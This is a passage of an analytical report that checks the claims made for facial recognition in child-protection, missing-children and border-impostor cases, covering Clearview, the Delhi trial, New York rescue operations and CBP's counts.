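In these totals, "identified" means that an officer credited Spotlight with helping to establish who a victim was, not that anyone brought the child to safety. Quartz highlighted the difference by comparing 9,000 people identified with 103 minors recovered by the end of 2016. That comparison is probably too harsh, because the two figures are more than two years apart and may not concern the same children. IEEE Spectrum lists nearly 6,000 identified trafficking victims and, separately, 100 rescued "victims of child abuse". If the 103 come from Thorn's work on abuse images, the recovery rate for trafficking victims remains unknown.

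### Named, located or removed from harm

The largest claims come from short operations in which specialists from many countries review old abuse images together. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), part of the US immigration agency ICE, ran three, all called Operation Renewed Hope. The International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children (ICMEC), a non-profit that trains police, held another in Ecuador with Clearview. The announcements of these operations use "identified" in several senses, which the table separates.

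| Operation | Unconfirmed | Confirmed | Removed from harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewed Hope, July–August 2023 | 311 "probable identifications" | 14 "positive contacts" | "several" |
| Renewed Hope II, February–March 2024 | 414 leads | 19 | 8 |
| Ecuador, March 2024 | not given | 110 | 51 |
| Renewed Hope III, February–March 2025 | 386 leads | 36 at first, over 150 more by June | over 100 "safeguarded" |

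In *“Operation Renewed Hope” identifies hundreds of child sexual abuse material victims* (2023), the Tim Tebow Foundation, a Christian charity that took part in the operation through ICMEC, quotes an HSI statement giving the 2023 figures. The foundation's headline and Click2Houston's, *311 child victims of sexual exploitation identified in ‘cold cases’* (2023), both omit the statement's word "probable", although the Click2Houston article includes it.

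In its June update, ICE (2025) made the even stronger claim that the first two operations had led to the "identification and rescue of over 300 exploited children". The original announcements reported 311 probable identifications in 2023 and 19 positive ones in 2024, 330 in total, but only eight rescues and "several" more. Investigators may have since confirmed many of the 2023 leads, but without a figure for how many, it looks as if ICE counted probable identifications as rescues.

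The third operation shows the same problem on a smaller scale. ICE (2025) announced 36 victims positively identified that March, along with leads containing the "probable identities" of others. The Tim Tebow Foundation's *Operation Renewed Hope III results in the tentative identification of 386 victims* (2025) counts every lead as a tentative identification. The word "tentative" is at least accurate, and the foundation gives a separate figure for the children safeguarded.

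ICMEC (2024) reported that in a single week, the Ecuador operation located and positively identified 110 previously unknown victims, rescued 51 children and led to eight arrests. Investigators from ten countries examined 2,198 photos and 995 videos from 74 confiscated devices. The 59 victims not counted as rescued may have grown up or escaped their abusers before the police found them, so the difference is not necessarily a failure. However, ICMEC made the announcement jointly with Clearview, and it has no breakdown by country that an outsider could check against police records. The National Child Protection Task Force has summed up its results as "hundreds of kids", which cannot be broken down even into victims identified and children rescued.

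HSI officials credited facial recognition, and artificial intelligence more generally, with fresh leads in the 2023 cases. Biometric Update's *US Homeland Security is using Clearview AI to crack pedophile cold cases*, citing *Forbes*, names Clearview as one of the tools. ICMEC called Clearview's software "a main resource" that generated leads for investigators to follow up. But ICE did not mention facial recognition in its account of the 2024 operation or in its 2025 announcements, and referred only to "sophisticated investigative techniques".

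Advocates have a good argument. Police had held much of this material for years without identifying the children, so they are unlikely to have named them all in the same three weeks without something new. But the operations introduced both the software and dozens of victim identification specialists, gathered in one place with time to work on cold cases. A record of which leads began with a face match would help separate the effects of the two. ICE's annual totals, which rose from 1,170 child victims in fiscal year 2022 to 1,806 in 2023 and then stayed level, do not help because they combine children identified with children rescued.

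### Adults in the advertisements

An advertisement that gives a woman's age as 25 may be for a child of 11, so Spotlight and Traffic Jam have to collect adults' advertisements too. Sex workers object that this lets the police identify people who sell sex by choice. Engadget's *Sex, lies, and surveillance* accuses Spotlight of helping police to profile and track sex workers without their consent. According to the article, 27 of Thorn's 31 non-profit partners also target adults and want to abolish consensual sex work. If that is right, sex workers have reason to doubt that searches will be limited to children.

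One of the marketing emails BuzzFeed obtained describes such a search. Clearview ran a picture from a woman's advertisement through its software and found her accounts on Instagram and the payment service Venmo. Her Instagram handle led police to a man they suspected of being her pimp, and they found his mugshot from an earlier arrest. The email, which ended with an offer of a free trial, presents his arrest as the success, although the software identified the woman. The story leaves out whether she was a victim, whether she wanted help and what happened to her afterwards.

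Defenders can reply that the advertisements are public and that a search for a missing girl flags only adults who resemble her. The first point is weaker, because a sex worker who posts a picture for clients has not published her legal name or her family's accounts, and a face search can connect the picture to both. Selling sex is a crime in most of the United States, so that connection can lead to an arrest. A rule that allowed searches only with photos of reported missing children would answer much of the objection if someone could audit it. GAO found gaps in both services' search records, so an auditor would have had little to examine.

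None of the totals above comes with a count of false leads. In a trafficking case, a false lead may send an officer to an appointment with an adult who looks like the missing child. The officer will usually see the mistake on meeting her, but this protects the investigation more than it protects her. In an abuse case, police may question the wrong family about a child who was never a victim. Ton-That says that Clearview is not meant to be the only basis for identifying anyone, and ICMEC describes further investigation after each lead. Such checks should catch most errors. In 2024 there were 414 leads and 19 confirmed victims, but many leads were still open, so the gap does not show that the rest were wrong. A later count of how many proved wrong would be easy to publish and very informative.

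### The Canadian audit and the 2020 pause

The most thorough outside check of a child protection claim comes from Canada. In January 2020 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, wrongly told the privacy commissioner that it had not used Clearview. After Clearview's client list was stolen, the RCMP admitted using the company's service and said it had done so mainly to identify, locate and rescue victims of online sexual abuse.

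When the commissioner asked for numbers, the RCMP reported 78 uses, of which 19 were to identify victims, 14 to find suspects on the run and 45 to test the software. Clearview's records listed 521 searches from RCMP accounts, of which 33, or about 6%, came from accounts labelled for victim identification. The commissioner concluded that the force had failed to account for about 85% of its searches.

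In its *Response to the Report by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner* (2021), the RCMP replied that it had counted investigative files while Clearview had counted searches, and that specialists often searched many images of one victim. The commissioner accepted that the 521 searches could conceivably belong to the 78 uses, but found that the RCMP had not accounted for them. That finding seems fair, since the missing 85% is not evidence that officers misused the software, but the logs do not support the claim that they used it mainly for children. In the United States, the ACLU of Northern California similarly found that internal records call into question ICE's claim that it used Clearview primarily for child exploitation and cybercrime cases.

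The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Special report* (2021), a set of questions and answers on the investigation, reports that the RCMP said it had identified two child victims with Clearview. If both came from the 19 victim identification uses, about one use in ten succeeded. This is a rough estimate from small numbers, and many people would consider such a rate well worth the effort. It is also one of the very few success rates that can be calculated in this field, and it took a regulator with legal powers to obtain it. RCMP witnesses later gave a much lower figure for use, three occasions, two of them by the child exploitation centre, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2022). They may have been counting results rather than searches.

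In March 2020 the RCMP restricted facial recognition to urgent cases involving child victims or an imminent threat to life, and in July Clearview withdrew from Canada. Biometric Update's *Canadian police reveal face biometrics tools used for missing persons investigations* reports that the RCMP also gave up Spotlight and Traffic Jam that year in response to public concern and an internal review. It had used facial recognition in missing-person cases since 2016.

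Some officers thought the pause was a mistake. Chief Superintendent Gordon Sage told the committee in May 2022 that investigators could not use the technology until an internal assessment was complete, and that "victims are at risk today" (openparliament.ca, 2022). Sage may be right. The force could test the claim by comparing how many victims it identified, and how quickly, before and after 2020. Changes in caseload and in other tools would complicate the comparison, but the force would not have to withhold a search for any child to make it.

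The RCMP has since returned to Traffic Jam, authorising it in January 2024 with facial recognition disabled, citing accuracy and minimal intrusion. The product's algorithms also limit what it collects about sex workers engaged in lawful activity, and officers are under a directive to concentrate on trafficking victims and missing people. The force evidently thinks advertisement searches are worth having even when they rely on text and phone numbers alone. According to Cornwall Seaway News' *RCMP lifts veil on use of emerging technologies to fight crime*, the RCMP plans for now to match faces only within evidence it has lawfully obtained, but expects to use facial recognition to identify criminals and victims in the future.

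## Announced totals of missing children found

A large total is harder to dismiss than a single story because one lucky case cannot explain it, but it is also harder to check because readers seldom learn how officials decided which children to count. Delhi police counted matches, while officials in New York counted children whom investigators had physically located. The New York count is far better evidence, but several companies have since associated themselves with the results.

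### The Delhi trial of April 2018

The Delhi trial grew out of a High Court case about missing children, *Sadhan Haldar v NCT of Delhi*. India's central government told the judges that a public research centre was developing facial recognition software, but gave no date for finishing it. Deccan Herald reports that the court would not wait for "the perfect software" and told Delhi police to begin a two-week trial by 20 February. Bachpan Bachao Andolan, an Indian children's charity, had a vendor ready, Vision Box, which would supply its product free for a year if police used it only to trace missing children. The Ministry of Women and Child Development objected that the offer had technical drawbacks, but the judges answered that software which "substantially serves the purpose" was enough.

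The February date passed without a trial. On 5 April, according to NDTV, a senior officer told the court that the police had obtained their own software but could not test it because the ministry had not handed over its data. The judges warned of contempt proceedings. Officials met within hours, and the ministry supplied records and photographs of about 700,000 missing children. Between 6 and 10 April the police ran the software on 45,000 children in children's homes. The ministry then told the court in an affidavit that 2,930 of them, or 6.5%, "could be recognised".

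Staff at the homes knew where these children were, but nobody knew which families were looking for them. A correct match could end a family's search, but it would not take a child out of danger, and it would count as a recovery only once someone had confirmed who the child was. The work of confirming identities had barely begun. The ministry had sent the matches to the government's computing agency for further details and promised to report back to the court.

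NDTV opened its report by saying that nearly 3,000 children had been "traced", then explained that efforts to reunite them with their families were still under way. The World Economic Forum went further, saying in its headline that India was using the technology to reunite children with their families. Together, these small changes in wording presented a list of unconfirmed matches as thousands of family reunions.

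### What police and ministry later told the court

Police gave the court a much poorer account of the software that same year. Tripathi and Jain report that the force put its accuracy at 2% and called this "not good", but they do not define accuracy. If 2% of matches were correct, about 59 of the 2,930 children were matched to the right record. If 2% of searches found the right record, that would be 900 of the 45,000 children. The police may also have measured accuracy on different photos. In any of these cases, it is hard to believe that nearly all the April matches were right.

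The next hearing probably took place in January 2019, since the judges adjourned it to 25 February. India TV reports that the court called it "most unacceptable" that the software had "not helped in cracking any missing children case". The judges were repeating what the parties had told them and had not investigated it themselves. Still, a police force has little to gain from letting a court believe that its new software has solved nothing, so the admission deserves some weight.

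The court also had figures from the police's anti-trafficking unit showing that 14,756 of the 19,916 children who had gone missing from Delhi in three years, or 74%, were back with their families. If the software had solved no case, all of them returned by other means. Any later claim that facial recognition helped in Delhi should therefore be compared with a recovery rate of about 74%. The judges had reason to be impatient. Ordinary methods had left 5,160 children untraced, and the father whose petition they were hearing had been looking since July 2014 for a daughter who disappeared at 13.

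On 23 August 2019 the judges asked why the software had matched fewer than 1% of children. Business Standard's *HC asks Delhi police to consider upgrading its facial recognition software* (2019) gives the replies. The ministry blamed the version the police had bought, which it said sometimes matched pictures of missing boys with pictures of girls. The police blamed the data, because only a few states had uploaded photos of their missing children. Both explanations may be true. Many children who end up in Delhi come from Bihar, Assam and West Bengal, and no program can match a child whose photo is not in the database. But matching boys with girls also suggests that nobody had taken the obvious step of comparing only records of the same sex, which would have removed about half of the comparisons and the mistakes they produced.

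The figure of under 1% may be consistent with the affidavit, because the judges may have meant a percentage of the 700,000 records. The April total of 2,930 matches is 0.4% of those records, so it may not have changed. But it is 6.5% of the children in homes, so if the judges meant a percentage of those children, fewer than 450 matches were left.

The 2,930 recognised children can be reconciled with the absence of solved cases in several ways. Most of the matches may have been wrong, or they may have been right but nobody completed the reunions. The explanation most favourable to the software is that the matches belonged to other states' cases, while the police were speaking only of children missing from Delhi. The judges told the ministry to draw up a chart of the children identified with the software, showing whether each had gone back to their family, which would distinguish between these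 explanations. So 16 months after the trial, the court still did not know how many of the 2,930 had gone home, and none of these reports gives a number.

### False matches in a search of that size

The size of the search is another reason for doubt, because expected false matches rise with the number of comparisons, and this search involved billions. The number of photos police searched is not public, so both columns in the table use assumed figures. The 200,000 figure is deliberately low to allow for records without a usable photo, while 700,000 is the number of records the ministry supplied.

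| False match rate | 45,000 children against 200,000 photos (9 billion comparisons) | 45,000 children against 700,000 photos (31.5 billion comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 9,000 | 31,500 |
| 1 in 10 million | 900 | 3,150 |
| 1 in 100 million | 90 | 315 |

Even on the low assumption, a false match rate of one in a million would produce about 9,000 false matches, three times the announced total. On the higher assumption, a rate of about 1 in 11 million would produce 2,930 false matches, enough to account for the entire total. A rate of 1 in 100 million would produce about 315, so some 2,600 of the announced matches could be correct. The announced matches could therefore be mostly correct or all false, and the threshold needed to determine which is not public. The 80% similarity cut-off that police disclosed in 2022 does not settle the question, because each product has its own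 scale of scores.

The table probably understates the software's errors in one respect, since false match rates tend to be higher for children than for adults. It may overstate them if the program returned only the best candidate for each child, or if officers compared names, ages and home districts before accepting a match, because either step would have removed many of the errors. But officers had little time for such comparisons, since checking 2,930 matches in four days means more than 700 a day.

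None of this makes the trial a bad idea. It scanned no passers-by, and most of the children had a strong interest in someone finding their families. Even 59 correct matches would be worth having, as long as someone checked the other 2,871 before telling any parent. A wrong match could give a family false hope or, at worst, place a child with strangers.

Other authorities also publish totals. Police in the southern Indian state of Telangana have credited reunions to Darpan, an app that compares photos of missing people with photos of people living in shelters. The city government of São Paulo publishes a running count of missing people located through Smart Sampa, a network of street cameras with live facial recognition that also looks for fugitives. Unlike Darpan, which searches for matches among people already in care, Smart Sampa scans whoever walks past. Readers cannot judge either total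 without knowing how many matches officers followed up and how many of those identified the wrong person.

### Reunions confirmed by DNA

A DNA test provides the confirmation that the Delhi total lacked. 潇湘晨报's *梅姨案运用AI人脸识别找回被拐儿童* (2026), a short report in the Chinese newspaper Xiaoxiang Morning Post, describes such tests in the "Aunt Mei" case, named after the nickname of a woman suspected of helping to sell abducted children in southern China. According to the newspaper's source, Shen Junliang, whose son Shen Cong was one of the victims, the police used facial recognition, sent out more than 100 officers from several departments in groups to search for the children, and took mouth swabs from students to compare their DNA. They found nine abducted children.

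Officers do not have to trust a face match if a DNA test will follow it. A child inherits one copy of each DNA marker from each parent, so a couple's biological child shares a copy with both of them at nearly every marker tested, while an unrelated child does not. Suppose a face search produces 50 candidates for one abducted boy, and one of them is right. The DNA test rules out the other 49, so the software only has to include the right boy among the candidates. This helps greatly when the family's only photo shows a toddler and the boy is now a teenager.

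DNA can prove that these were the right nine children, but not that facial recognition led the police to them. The headline credits the software, but more than 100 officers were also searching. If they took swabs only from students the software had picked out, it may have saved them an enormous amount of work. If they swabbed whole schools, the laboratory could have found the children without any face matching. Shen is well placed to know and has every reason to care about the outcome, but his account does not make clear which happened.

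A DNA test also provides no information about the children the search missed. A student whose face scored too low to be a candidate might never be asked for a swab. The newspaper does not give the number of students tested, so readers cannot work out how many unrelated young people gave DNA samples for each child found. A test can establish parentage, but it does not settle what should happen next, which may depend on whether the people who raised the child knew of the abduction, or whether a teenager wants to live with parents who are strangers.

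### New York's rescue operations

The New York totals avoid Delhi's main weakness, because they count young people whom investigators had found. Since October 2024 the state's Missing Persons Clearinghouse has run four short operations with the National Child Protection Task Force, a non-profit based in Arkansas. Garlock, writing for a publication on missing-child work, describes the second, held around Albany in March 2025. About 100 people worked in four teams in a hotel ballroom. Each team had a detective from the police force responsible for the case, a crime analyst with access to local police records, a probation official, someone from social services and specialists from national child protection groups. The teams could search public records, track phones and follow social media accounts. They located 63 children in three days, and the total later rose to 71 as they finished work they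 had begun.

The fourth operation covered Long Island and Queens and ended in early October 2026. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Dozens of missing Long Island children found during 3-day rescue operation*, published by Newsday, that 40 agencies and organisations examined 70 cases and located 34 children and teenagers in three days. They were between 7 and 18 years old and had been missing for between a few days and a decade. Another 31 cases remained open. The other five presumably involve the "several" others whom investigators located but who refused to go home or were by then adults.

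Patrick Ryder, the police commissioner of Nassau County, told Newsday that investigators had located many of the young people through cellphone tracking, social media or other tools. CBS News' *Westchester County missing child rescue operation locates 43 runaways in 3 days* reports that specialists in the third operation examined social media, gaming platforms and messaging apps. Neither account mentions facial recognition.

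Face matching seems to have played some part on Long Island. CaraComp's *New York Missing Children* (2026), citing the television station PIX11, reports that investigators compared photos of the missing with thousands of publicly available images. The task force's chief executive, Kevin Branzetti, reportedly said that this can turn up sex advertisements, old photos on accounts nobody knew about and links between accounts. If so, face matching and phone tracking can both explain how a child was found, because a face match may lead to an unknown account, and the account to a phone that investigators can track. In such a case, a police commissioner's summary of how officers found the child would not mention the match, even though it was essential.

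According to Ryder, the task force also has tools that police may be unable to use without a subpoena. The organisers see this as an advantage of working together. Civil liberties groups would object that a subpoena is a legal check on what the police can obtain, and that a partnership with a non-profit may let them avoid it. This concern belongs in an assessment of the task force, whether or not finding 34 children outweighs it, and the total number of children found does not reflect it.

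### One total and several claimants

Clearview AI announced the Long Island result on the same day as the officials. Its headline matches the one the state used for Westchester eight months earlier, except for the place and the number of children located. In the subtitle on the trade site Police1, which labels the release as sponsored by Clearview AI, the company is described as partnering with the task force "to find children at risk of exploitation and harm". In the Westchester release, the same words follow the name of the state's Division of Criminal Justice Services, which coordinated that operation. Partners often share a template for press releases, so the resemblance may be innocent. But a reader who sees only the company's version could easily take Clearview for an organiser.

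Clearview may well have helped on Long Island, but nobody has published how much. There is no sign of a dispute like the one BuzzFeed News uncovered in 2020, when New York police denied that Clearview had played any role in a case the company was advertising.

The Westchester operation of February 2026 has a similar history. In *Westchester County Missing Child Rescue Operation Leads to the Location* (2026), Penlink, which sells software for digital investigations, credits the result to more than 70 organisations and to "technology and data", but does not describe what its own products contributed. The state's release, reprinted as Yonkers Times' *Westchester Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location of 43 Children*, thanks many partners by name, but not Penlink or Clearview. Either may still have taken part, because the release does not name all 70. It thanks Meta, Snap,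 TikTok, Stripe, Google, Block, Verizon and PayPal for answering urgent requests quickly.

Several organizations can count the same child in their totals without any of them lying. For example, a face match might lead to a girl's second social media account. An analyst's software then links that account to a third, the platform hands over the address from which she last logged in, and a detective knocks on the door. Everyone involved helped to find her and can count her. If each of the eight companies that the state thanked advertised the 43 young people located in Westchester, their totals would add up to 344 recoveries.

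Accounts differ even on the number of young people. AMBER Advocate, a publication for people who work on missing-child cases, gives 46 for Westchester, but the photo beside that figure shows the team in front of a screen that reads 42.

| Operation | First official figure | Other published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Buffalo area, October 2024 | 47 | none |
| Albany area, March 2025 | 63 | 71, after the teams finished their work |
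| Westchester, February 2026 | 43 | 44 (Penlink), 46 (AMBER Advocate) |
| Long Island and Queens, autumn 2026 | 34 | 37 (CaraComp, citing PIX11) |

With the later figure for Albany, the official numbers add up to 195, but Branzetti put the total for all four operations at 202. The most likely explanation is that investigators kept finding people after each announcement, as they did in Albany. The differences are small and may all be honest, but a total with no cut-off date or definition is hard for others to verify.

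CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, published an article with the headline "Face Matching Found 37 Kids". But the article itself says that face matching "helped" to locate the children and that every match is only a lead until a person has checked it.

A participant can instead report its own share. Operation Light Shine's *Operation Statewide Shield* describes a Florida operation that located 163 children, and the non-profit credits the task force it supports with 32 of them. If every participant did this, someone would notice if the shares added up to more than the total. But a whole team located those 32 children, so readers cannot tell from the figure what any particular program contributed.

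The New York organisers could find out whether face matching made a difference by recording, each time a child is found, which lead produced the address, whether a face match contributed to it and whether another lead already pointed to the same place. This would take very little effort, since Long Island would have needed only 34 short notes.

### How many would have come home anyway

Most missing children in New York come home without a special operation. People reported 10,629 children missing to the state's police in 2025, 94% of them as runaways. Police closed 10,672 cases that year, including some from earlier years, and had 1,079 open at year's end. The four operations located 202 young people in two years, equal to just under 1% of the number of cases police would close in two years at the 2025 rate.

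This comparison is unfair to the operations because they take on harder cases than average. Greater Long Island reports that most missing children in its area turn up or return home within a few days. Statewide, New York has about 29 new cases a day and 1,079 open ones. If the number of open cases is roughly steady, dividing it by the number of new cases per day gives the average time a case stays open, which is about 37 days. If most cases end within days, a minority must last much longer to produce an average that high.

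An operation that works through a list of open cases will include many from this minority. The young people in the Albany operation were between 2 and 17 years old when they were reported missing and between 6 and 22 when investigators found them.

The same figures give a rough estimate of how many of the 70 Long Island cases would have ended without the operation. If police close 88 cases in three days with 1,079 open, they close about 8% of them, which would be about six of the 70. The task force located 34 young people in the same time. The 8% is probably too high for cases that have been open for years, since most closures involve children who have only just disappeared, and it may be too low for the recent runaways on the list. Even if the true rate was three times as high, the task force located about twice as many young people as would be expected without the operation. This is good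 evidence that the operation found young people sooner than police otherwise would have.

Three days understates the effort, however. Garlock reports that the Albany operation took months to plan and that some cases closed quickly because team members had started on them beforehand. If Long Island's teams did the same, some of the 34 results are partly due to work done in the weeks before. The organisers also choose where to hold an operation and which cases to take, and they may understandably prefer those with a promising lead. It would help to know how many of a similar group of cases, left to the usual procedures, closed over the following month or two.

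The estimate also applies to the whole operation rather than to facial recognition specifically. Frank Messana, a detective lieutenant in Suffolk County, told Newsday that the three days "really allowed us to take a deep dive into these cases". Tim Williams, who manages the Clearinghouse, said that the Albany operation concentrated on runaways because police often overlook them. If lack of police attention is the problem, three days of a detective's full attention might achieve much of the result without new software. It is equally possible that the detectives would have made no progress in those days without it.

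### Found, and missing again

Branzetti told Newsday that about half of the young people whom investigators locate typically go missing again. At that rate, about 17 of the 34 on Long Island would disappear again. Garlock similarly reports that about half of the cases that police in New York classify as runaways involve a child who has gone missing before. A child who runs away and is found three times can add three recoveries to the official totals. A better search tool could therefore raise the number of recoveries without reducing the number of nights children spend away from home.

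A recovery can matter a great deal even if it does not last, because a few nights off the street or one conversation with a social worker may prevent serious harm. Nassau police found a 17-year-old in Manhattan with a known felon. Investigators in Westchester located a teenager who had run away while pregnant, and were able to offer help to her and her newborn.

Some runaways, though, have good reasons for leaving, and Ryder acknowledged that some may have problems at home. Facial recognition can help other people find a child who has fled violence and does not want to be found, and returning the child to the same address could do harm. The New York organisers have tried to deal with this by adding social services to the Albany teams, after learning from the first operation, and by offering medical care, counselling and safe places to stay on Long Island. These services may have more influence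 than the search on whether a child goes missing again. One way to find out would be to check how many of the 202 young people were living somewhere safe after six months.

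## Counts of false documents caught at airports and borders

Success stories about missing children rarely include the number of searches police ran. Border agencies know how many travellers they have checked, so their results are easier to assess. Since 2018, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has counted the impostors it has caught by comparing faces. These are people who used someone else's documents.

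### From the booth to secondary inspection

*CBP Complied with Facial Recognition Policies to Identify International Travelers at Airports* (2022), an audit by the Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security, describes the American check in detail. The U.S. Customs and Border Protection rule that now governs the system (2025) does too.

1. Before the flight lands, the software uses the passenger list to assemble a gallery of photos of the people on board, from passports, visas and earlier border crossings.
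2. At the booth, an officer photographs the traveller, and the software compares the picture with the gallery. A match brings up the traveller's record, and the officer then decides whether to admit the person.
3. If nothing in the gallery matches, the officer scans the passport, and the software compares the new picture with the digital photo on its chip.
4. If that comparison fails too, the officer must send anyone aged 14 or over to secondary inspection. For younger children the officer may override the result.
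5. In secondary inspection, officers question the traveller and may take fingerprints. They need a supervisor's approval to release anyone whose face did not match.

The second step is a one-to-many search limited to the photos for one flight, and the third is a one-to-one check. People who cross the land border on foot go straight to a one-to-one check because they have no passenger list. Some honest travellers fail the second step because the gallery has no photo of them, for instance when they visit for the first time without a visa.

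American citizens may decline the photo and ask an officer to check their passport by eye. Only about 0.13% of those arriving by air do so. Still, several of the impostors described below carried American passports, so they could have declined the photo and been checked only by an officer.

### Borrowed passports and forged ones

The system is well suited to catching borrowed passports. The passenger list carries the owner's name, so the gallery should contain the owner's photo, and the passport's chip also holds one. The impostor's face should not match either photo.

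Whether facial recognition can catch a false passport depends on how it was falsified. If a forger has put a new photo into a real person's passport, comparing the bearer's face with the printed photo will miss the forgery, but comparing it with the government's own photo of the owner can catch it. An invented identity has no photo on file, so its bearer fails to match. An honest first-time visitor might also fail to match, so someone has to notice that the passport itself is false. A genuine passport that its bearer obtained with false papers passes every comparison, and a passport with a morphed photo, which blends two people's faces, may pass too.

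Counterfeit documents seem to be a more common problem than impostors. Sabatino (2026), who heads CBP's field operations, told a House subcommittee in *Smarter Borders, Safer Nation* that the agency intercepts three counterfeit documents on an average day, or about 1,100 a year. The face checks have caught roughly 300 impostors a year. Sabatino also said that CBP turns away nearly 1,200 inadmissible people a day, so these impostors make up less than 0.1% of the people it turns away.

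### The identity card in the shoe

The best-known case dates from August 2018. According to Fortune, a man arriving from Brazil presented a French passport at Dulles airport, where CBP had introduced the system three days earlier. The agency said the facial comparison showed he was an impostor, which implies that the passport was genuine and belonged to someone else. He became "visibly nervous" in secondary inspection, and officers searched him and found a Republic of Congo identity card, with a photo that matched him, under an insert in his shoe.

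CBP released a partly redacted picture of the card, which is good evidence that the man had a second identity. But Fortune noted that the agency offered no independent verification that the software had flagged him. The card doesn't prove this, because officers found it only after they had decided to search him, and an officer who distrusted the passport might have sent him to the same room without an alert from the software.

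Less than three weeks after the system's introduction, CBP announced another catch at Dulles. HSToday's *Second Impostor in Three Weeks Caught by CBP Biometric Verification Technology* describes a 26-year-old woman who arrived from Accra with an American passport that was not hers. The Inspector General's audit lists only five impostors at Dulles in the 29 months to September 2021. This does not support the idea that officers had been missing many impostors, as two catches in three weeks might suggest.

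### The agency's running total

Most of CBP's totals reached the public through the trade press. i360Gov's *CBP's facial biometrics program has caught 26 alleged imposters* summarises a report on the first three months. Biometric Update's *CBP built out more face biometrics capabilities during COVID doldrums of 2020* gives the next total, 7 impostors at airports and 285 at land crossings. Biometric Update followed the count through 2021 in *CBP biometric facial comparison boosts fast, secure processing at US border entries* and *CBP biometrics for border entry expand in Texas as imposter apprehended*. Later totals appeared in Gilmer's *Facial Scans Catch ‘Impostors’ at Border as Agencies Embrace Use*, HSToday and Federal News Network.

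| Date of report | Impostors since 2018 | Travellers checked | Travellers per impostor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 26 | not given | – | i360Gov |
| February 2021 | 292 | not given | – | Biometric Update |
| April 2021 | about 600 | over 68 million | 113,000 | Biometric Update |
| September 2021 | 900 | nearly 100 million | 111,000 | Biometric Update |
| Undated, probably early 2022 | over 1,000 | not given | – | Gilmer |
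| Undated | over 1,450 | over 171 million | 118,000 | HSToday |
| Undated | over 1,600 | 223 million | 139,000 | Federal News Network |
| October 2025 | over 2,000 | not given | – | U.S. Customs and Border Protection |

The number of travellers is a count of checks, so someone who walks across the border every day is counted hundreds of times a year. It also seems to include people leaving the country, although the impostors counted were trying to enter. Both make impostors look rarer among people arriving than they are.

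CBP caught few of the impostors at airports, although the famous cases happened there. Troy Miller, then the agency's deputy commissioner, said it had caught the "vast majority" of the first 1,000 at the Mexican border, after it installed the system at pedestrian crossings. The figures for September 2021 allow a rough comparison. The Inspector General counted 51.1 million airport arrivals since May 2019 and 39 impostors, or 1 in 1.3 million. That leaves about 850 impostors among fewer than 49 million other checks, or at least 1 in 57,000. By this estimate, impostors were over 20 times as common at the land border.

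The total of over 2,000 in the October 2025 rule comes from CBP's website. The agency cites the page as of October 2023 in one place and as of April 2025 in another, with nearly the same figure both times, so the count may have been out of date when the rule was published.

Identity Week's *CBP doubles down on seamless Global Entry* reports a far larger number from a speech Sabatino gave in 2025. By its account, CBP had processed 803 million travellers and made 22,000 "positive interceptions" of people with false or fraudulent identities. If both figures are right, CBP caught ten times as many impostors in about two years as in the previous five. The reporter may have added a zero to 2,200, or Sabatino may have been counting more kinds of fraud. Until CBP explains the difference, over 2,000 is the safer figure.

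### What the Inspector General examined

The audit is the best outside check on these counts, although it covers only airports. The auditors analysed the records of all 51.1 million arrivals to see whether officers had followed the rules when a face did not match. They found that officers had sent about 23,000 travellers to secondary inspection, as the rules required, and they made no recommendations.

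Officers used to be able to override the software when it reported a mismatch for an adult. CBP's covert tests between November 2018 and August 2019 showed the risk, as officers did not always identify testers who came through the booths posing as impostors, although they mostly followed procedures. CBP then tightened its instructions. It later removed the override for travellers aged 14 and over, made the referral compulsory and had the system alert a supervisor to each mismatch.

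The audit's list of the 39 impostors covers a period beginning in May 2019, but the first arrived on 26 September 2020. CBP therefore caught none at airports for almost 17 months and then 39 in a year. Some public commenters on the draft rule had pointed out that CBP reported no airport impostors for fiscal year 2020. The agency replied that it had processed more people with facial recognition that year, but that a 42% drop in travel may have affected the number of impostors. The drop in travel can't fully explain the gap, because ten of the 17 months came before the pandemic closed borders, and travel was still depressed when the catches began.

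The catches may have risen because officers could no longer override mismatches. If so, the records would be strong evidence for the software, since it would have been flagging impostors whom officers then let in. But CBP was also adding airports, and it may have started to record cases more carefully. The date when the override ended would help to decide between these explanations, but it is not in the audit. CBP could settle the matter by checking who the travellers with overridden mismatches were.

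According to the list, CBP refused entry to 22 of the 39, admitted two with orders to appear before an immigration judge, and admitted the other 15 as American citizens. A citizen can be an impostor too, as in the audit's example of a man who presented his brother's valid American passport. Five of the 15 had criminal records, which gave them a motive to hide who they were. HSToday's statement that CBP used the technology to prevent over 1,450 impostors "from illegally entering" can't be right if the rest resemble these 39, since CBP admitted 17 of the 39.

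The audit's list supports at least one press release. HSToday's *CBP Stops Imposters at Washington-Dulles International Airport* reports that two Cameroonian women arrived from Brussels on 5 April 2021 with American passports. The software reported a mismatch for each, and both admitted in separate interviews to buying the passports. The audit lists two impostors refused entry at Dulles that day. The list uses CBP's data, so it is not fully independent, but reporters had less evidence than this in 2018.

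### Honest travellers stopped for each impostor

The total of 1,600 impostors among 223 million travellers is about 1 in 139,000. Suppose that 1% of honest travellers fail to match and that officers stop every one of them. They would then stop about 1,400 honest travellers for each impostor they caught:

139,000 × 0.01 = 1,390

This calculation assumes that each traveller gets only one comparison, that the 1% applies equally everywhere and that CBP caught all 1,600 because of a mismatch. The first assumption is the weakest, because at airports a traveller who fails to match the gallery gets a second comparison with the passport chip, and most honest people pass it.

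If officers had sent 1% of the 51.1 million airport arrivals in the audit to secondary inspection, they would have stopped 511,000 people, or about 13,000 for each of the 39 impostors. They actually sent 23,000, or 0.045%, about 590 for each impostor. Officers at land crossings may stop far fewer people per impostor because impostors are much more common there. At the same referral rate, they would stop about 26, but this is a guess, since pedestrians don't get the gallery comparison and may fail more often.

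A figure of 590 is a small burden by the standards of an airport. It amounts to about 26 referrals a day across the whole country, or one about every nine days at the average airport among the 238 that CBP had equipped. Each referral may delay an honest traveller or make them miss a connection, and CBP acknowledges that mismatches have sometimes led to improper delays. Most people would probably accept this many extra interviews in return for a reliable check, so how much the check adds matters more than the number of interviews.

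### The benefits claimed in the 2025 rule

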